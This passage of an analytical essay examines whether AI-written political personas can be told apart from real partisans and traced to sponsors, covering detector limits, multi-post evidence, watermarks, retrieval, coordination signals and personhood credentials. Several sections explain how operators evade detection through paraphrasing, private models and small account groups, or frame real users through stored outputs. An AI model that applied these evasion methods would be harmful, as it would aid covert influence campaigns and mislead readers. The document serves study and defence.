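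The argument is sound if "match" means that every possible series of posts is equally likely to come from either of them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, no matter how many posts there are. If the match is only close, the ratio can differ from 1. Investigators who named sponsors have also seldom relied on posts alone.

### The limit that overlap sets

Total variation distance measures how far two sources of text are from matching. Let P(x) be the probability that a real partisan writes the text x, and Q(x) the probability that the persona does. Then:

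TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum covers every possible text. The distance is 0 if the two sources match exactly and 1 if no text could come from both. It equals the largest difference between sensitivity and false positive rate that any detector can achieve.

Suppose 55% of a persona's posts are polite, compared with 45% of a partisan's, and the posts differ in no other way. The distance between the two distributions is 0.10. The best possible detector labels every polite post AI-written, so it catches 55% of the persona's posts and wrongly flags 45% of the partisan's. If half of the posts come from each, it classifies 55% of them correctly.

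Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on the AUC of any detector:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The table shows what different distances allow.

| Distance | Highest AUC | Highest accuracy if half the texts are AI | Most AI texts caught if 1% of human texts are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 55% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 0.68 | 60% | 21% |
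| 0.50 | 0.88 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.99 | 94.5% | 90% |

The formula doesn't specify the distance. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection a "transient phenomenon" that lasts only until models approximate human text well enough.

The evidence for this assumption is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues tested it on artificial three-token sequences and on four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. To make the GPT-2 calculation manageable, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. Merging words hides differences between texts, so a falling estimate doesn't prove that the real distance fell.

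### How closely models imitate real users

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit in one-sentence replies. A trained classifier distinguished these replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy at first, and with 70% to 80% accuracy after the researchers tried to make them more human. Half the texts were AI-written, so 70% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.40.

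Emotional tone often revealed which replies came from models. Replies that were harder to detect also tended to differ more in meaning from what the real user had written. This could matter to an operator, who needs a persona to make a particular point as well as sound human.

Eight of the nine models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. The ninth had 70 billion and was no more convincing, but it is still far behind the best models of late 2026. The classifier had also learned from examples of each model's replies, which an investigator facing a new operation wouldn't have. The study shows that imitation was harder than many people assumed, but it's weak evidence about what the strongest models can do now.

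### What many posts can reveal

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the impossibility argument covers only detection from a single text. An investigator can collect many texts, for example from a Twitter account. They proved that small differences between human and AI text add up, so enough independent posts make detection possible unless the two sources match exactly.

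The next table applies this to the detector that is right about 55% of single posts. The detector classifies each post separately, and the majority of those results decides whether the account is labeled a persona, with a coin toss for ties. The last column assumes that 5% of accounts are personas.

| Independent posts | Accounts judged correctly | Flagged accounts that are personas |
|---|---|---|
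| 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 20 | 67% | 10% |
| 200 | 92% | 38% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

By Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the total variation distance (TV) quadruples the number of posts. At a distance of 0.01, the majority vote would need about 20,000 posts to be right 92% of the time. An unmistakable slip can reveal a persona much sooner. If one post in 100 contains a chatbot's refusal to answer, an investigator who reads 300 posts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

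Their experiments also showed large gains, but they used passages from news and Wikipedia, which are longer than most replies. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. A second independent passage would normally raise it only to about 0.81, so some other feature of the test probably helped.

### Why one account's posts are not independent

A real partisan who is polite in one post will probably be polite in the next, so giving the detector more of her posts may only increase its confidence in a wrong classification.

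Even a weak tendency of this kind matters. Suppose the correlation between the detector's results on any two posts by the same account is r = 0.05. Then n posts are worth only this many independent ones:

n / [1 + r(n − 1)]

The result is 18 with 200 posts and just under 20 with 1,000. It cannot exceed 20, so the detector in the table would stay at about 67% accuracy no matter how many posts it analyzed.

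In a second theorem, Chakraborty and colleagues allow for dependent posts and show that detection then requires more of them. The theorem assumes that posts fall into groups, such as topics, and that only posts in the same group depend on each other. But a person's habits affect everything she writes. If all her posts belong to one group, the number required grows with the number collected, and the investigator may never have enough.

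The deeper difficulty is that real partisans write differently from one another. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that neither the impossibility result nor the reply to it covers a case in which human writing varies between people and nobody knows how a given individual writes. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 11.6%, so AI help made the writing look more human. Those detectors were from 2023, and a later study of detectors built for one standardized exam found no bias against non-native speakers. But nobody has built a detector around the full variety of people who argue about politics online.

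An investigator therefore has to ask whether any real partisan could plausibly have written an account's posts. An operator needs to match only one such person. If the match is exact, collecting more posts doesn't help the investigator, because each post has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product of a thousand such ratios is still 1.

Later research supports parts of both positions. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that repeated rewriting can, under certain conditions, bring a model's text as close as desired to one person's writing. Their main result assumes, implausibly, that a single number describes how that person chooses between phrasings on every subject. How close the text can get also depends on how many samples of the person's writing are available, so some difference would probably remain in practice.

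Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, tested detectors on machine text that imitated particular people's styles. Single texts got past every detector they tried, but the detectors became effective again when given more texts. On Reddit, the imitation worked until the detectors had about 50 comments, and on blogs it failed after about five posts. They concluded that investigators should judge accounts by many posts, and noted that platforms keep users' full histories.

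That advice doesn't help with accounts that post very little. The 59 accounts Linvill identified in the data-center campaign had each posted only two or three times. An investigator could combine their posts, but only after finding another reason to think the accounts belonged together.

### Machine authorship, deception and sponsorship

The table shows how machine authorship, deception and sponsorship can vary independently.

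| Case | AI wrote the posts | The account deceives readers | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voter has a chatbot polish her own arguments | Partly | No | None |
| A troll-farm employee types posts as an invented voter | No | Yes | The troll farm's client |
| A party runs an AI persona that praises it | Yes | Yes | The party |
| Opponents run the same persona to embarrass the party | Yes | Yes | The opponents |

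People who treat machine authorship as proof of deception will make more mistakes as honest use of AI spreads. Suppose 5% of accounts are AI personas and the rest are real partisans, 20% of whom also write with AI. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 24% of accounts, and only about one in five of those would be a persona. If half of the real partisans wrote with AI, it would be fewer than one in ten. Better text detection can't solve this problem, because the detector in this example already makes no errors.

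Schnell describes a chain of increasingly strong claims: that a text resembles AI writing, that AI produced it, that a particular person used AI, and that this person broke a rule. Each claim needs its own evidence. An accusation about a political account usually adds another claim, about who runs the deceptive account.

An observer can't justify that last step from the posts alone. The two personas at the bottom of the table could publish exactly the same words, so the text would give no reason to suspect one sponsor over the other. This was already true of operations run by people, such as the false flag that a secret project claimed to have run in Alabama in 2017. Language models remove clues such as a foreign operator's grammatical mistakes, but a sponsor who wanted to frame a foreign government could always imitate those.

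### What remains outside the text

More fluent writing doesn't hide the fact that accounts share the same links, repost each other or act at the same times. But small groups can still go undetected. By the limits Iannucci and colleagues worked out, no reliable test of timing can find ten coordinating accounts among 10,000 if their average signal is below about 1.24. For 50 accounts the threshold is 0.47, so a smaller group can coordinate much more closely without being detectable. Splitting a network into small groups with different habits used to require more staff, and AI makes it cheaper.

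Investigators can combine evidence from several kinds of behavior, as *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) proposes, but they still have to rule out that the accounts belong to genuine supporters.

An investigator can also create new evidence by asking questions. Schnell shows that an investigator who bases each question on the previous answer can learn at least as much as one who follows a fixed list, and possibly much more. When Gallwitz and Kreil contacted three suspected bots, all three were real people. But an AI persona can also answer messages, and a real person may ignore them, so an offline meeting would be more convincing.

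The next table shows which evidence survives if operators run an open-weight model on their own machines.

| Evidence | Operator uses a company's model | Operator runs a model privately |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and draft reports | The company may have them | Only on the operator's computers |
| Watermark in the text | Possible if the company adds one | The operator can choose a model without one |
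| Logins and devices on the social platform | The platform has them | Unchanged |
| Timing, links and reposts | Partly public | Unchanged |
| Emails, invoices and witnesses | Available through leaks or legal action | Unchanged |

The impossibility proof doesn't cover a company searching its own records. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposed searching a model's stored outputs for something similar to a suspicious text. The search can succeed even if the text reads exactly like a person's, because the company is looking for a record that its model produced the text.

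Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing reduced this approach's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. They also found that it could implicate innocent people. If someone asks the model to reword a real person's text, the company stores the reworded version, and a later search wrongly identifies the original as AI-written. The attack worked every time in their tests. A political opponent could do the same to a real partisan's posts, though the company could check whether its record was older than the post. Storing everyone's conversations for such searches would also seriously harm privacy.

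Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's word choices, have similar problems. In one test on passages of about 300 tokens, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts caught 99.3% of watermarked passages before paraphrasing and 9.7% after. People can also learn a watermark's pattern and write text that falsely appears watermarked.

Operators who use private models can still give themselves away when they register accounts, connect to the platform or, as they usually must, pay someone. One careless login from Moscow helped investigators trace the Russian bot farm. If each account independently had a 1% chance of a revealing mistake, an operator with 50 accounts would have a 39% chance of making at least one, and an operator with 500 would have a 99% chance. Careful automation could reduce these mistakes, but it could also repeat the same one across the whole network.

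### Personhood credentials and signed records

A platform that can't recognize personas by their writing could ask each account to prove that a person is behind it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that would do this without revealing who the person is. An issuer, such as a government, would check people partly offline and give each of them at most one credential. The holder would then register with a service under a pseudonym, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Each service would see a different pseudonym, and nobody could link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer shared their data.

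Credentials help mainly by limiting how many accounts one person can open. If a platform allows one account per credential and trusts one issuer, someone who wants 50 accounts needs credentials from 50 people. Such a system would have stopped the student who invented millions of net neutrality commenters.

A personhood credential wouldn't stop paid humans. Each employee of the Internet Research Agency could have held one, if the platform trusted an issuer they could use. Operators could also rent credentials or pay people to publish AI-written posts from their own accounts. A credential proves that a person obtained it, but not that that person writes or believes the posts. Because it hides the holder's identity, it also provides no evidence about a sponsor.

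How much anonymity people lose depends on the issuer as well as the cryptography. An issuer that can't see what people post still knows who applied, and could refuse a credential to a dissident or an undocumented migrant. People who don't trust the promise of privacy may say less. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers so that none becomes too powerful, but this weakens the limit on accounts. If a platform accepts five issuers and each person can use all of them, ten people could run 50 accounts. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such systems, describes using iris patterns to check that each person is unique. That would reduce the need for official papers, but people would have to trust someone with a scan of their eyes.

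The 2024 proposal also assumed that AI could not pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. Designers can no longer take the second assumption for granted, and anyone who broke the cryptography behind a credential might be able to forge it in bulk.

Content provenance works on individual posts instead of accounts. A camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record of how it made or edited a file, so others can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it. Schnell notes that a valid signature doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete. A paid troll could retype a chatbot's answer into an app that truthfully records it as typed, or write the post without AI and get an entirely accurate record.

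The lack of a signed record is weak evidence that a post is fake while few people use the signing system. If every fake post and 95% of genuine ones lack a record, its absence has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. Signing also conflicts with anonymity, because a signature that names the author could endanger a whistleblower, while one that hides the author leaves readers unsure who is behind the post.

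### How far the pessimists are right

The pessimistic case is strongest for ordinary readers. Someone scrolling through replies sees only a few posts from each account and has no access to logins or payments. Many of the genuine replies may also be AI-polished. A patient operator with a private model could imitate real partisans, keep each group of accounts small and stay below what outsiders can detect. The platform might still discover the operation, but readers would have to take its word for it, and those who distrust the platform could reasonably remain unconvinced.

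Attribution may still be possible when AI personas are fluent, because an operator who wants to influence a debate usually needs more than one convincing account. A persona that perfectly copied a real partisan's opinions, habits and timing would add only one more ordinary voice. To have much effect, the operator would usually need many such personas or would have to make them promote something together, and either choice creates evidence that a single account doesn't. The operator may also leave evidence in instructions to employees and in reports and invoices to a client.

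This second argument seems stronger on the question of principle. The impossibility result applies only to an observer who has nothing but text, and only if the match is exact. The emails and financial records in the net neutrality case would have been equally good evidence even if a language model had worded each comment differently. But the investigators needed legal powers and about four years, and the FCC had voted long before they finished.
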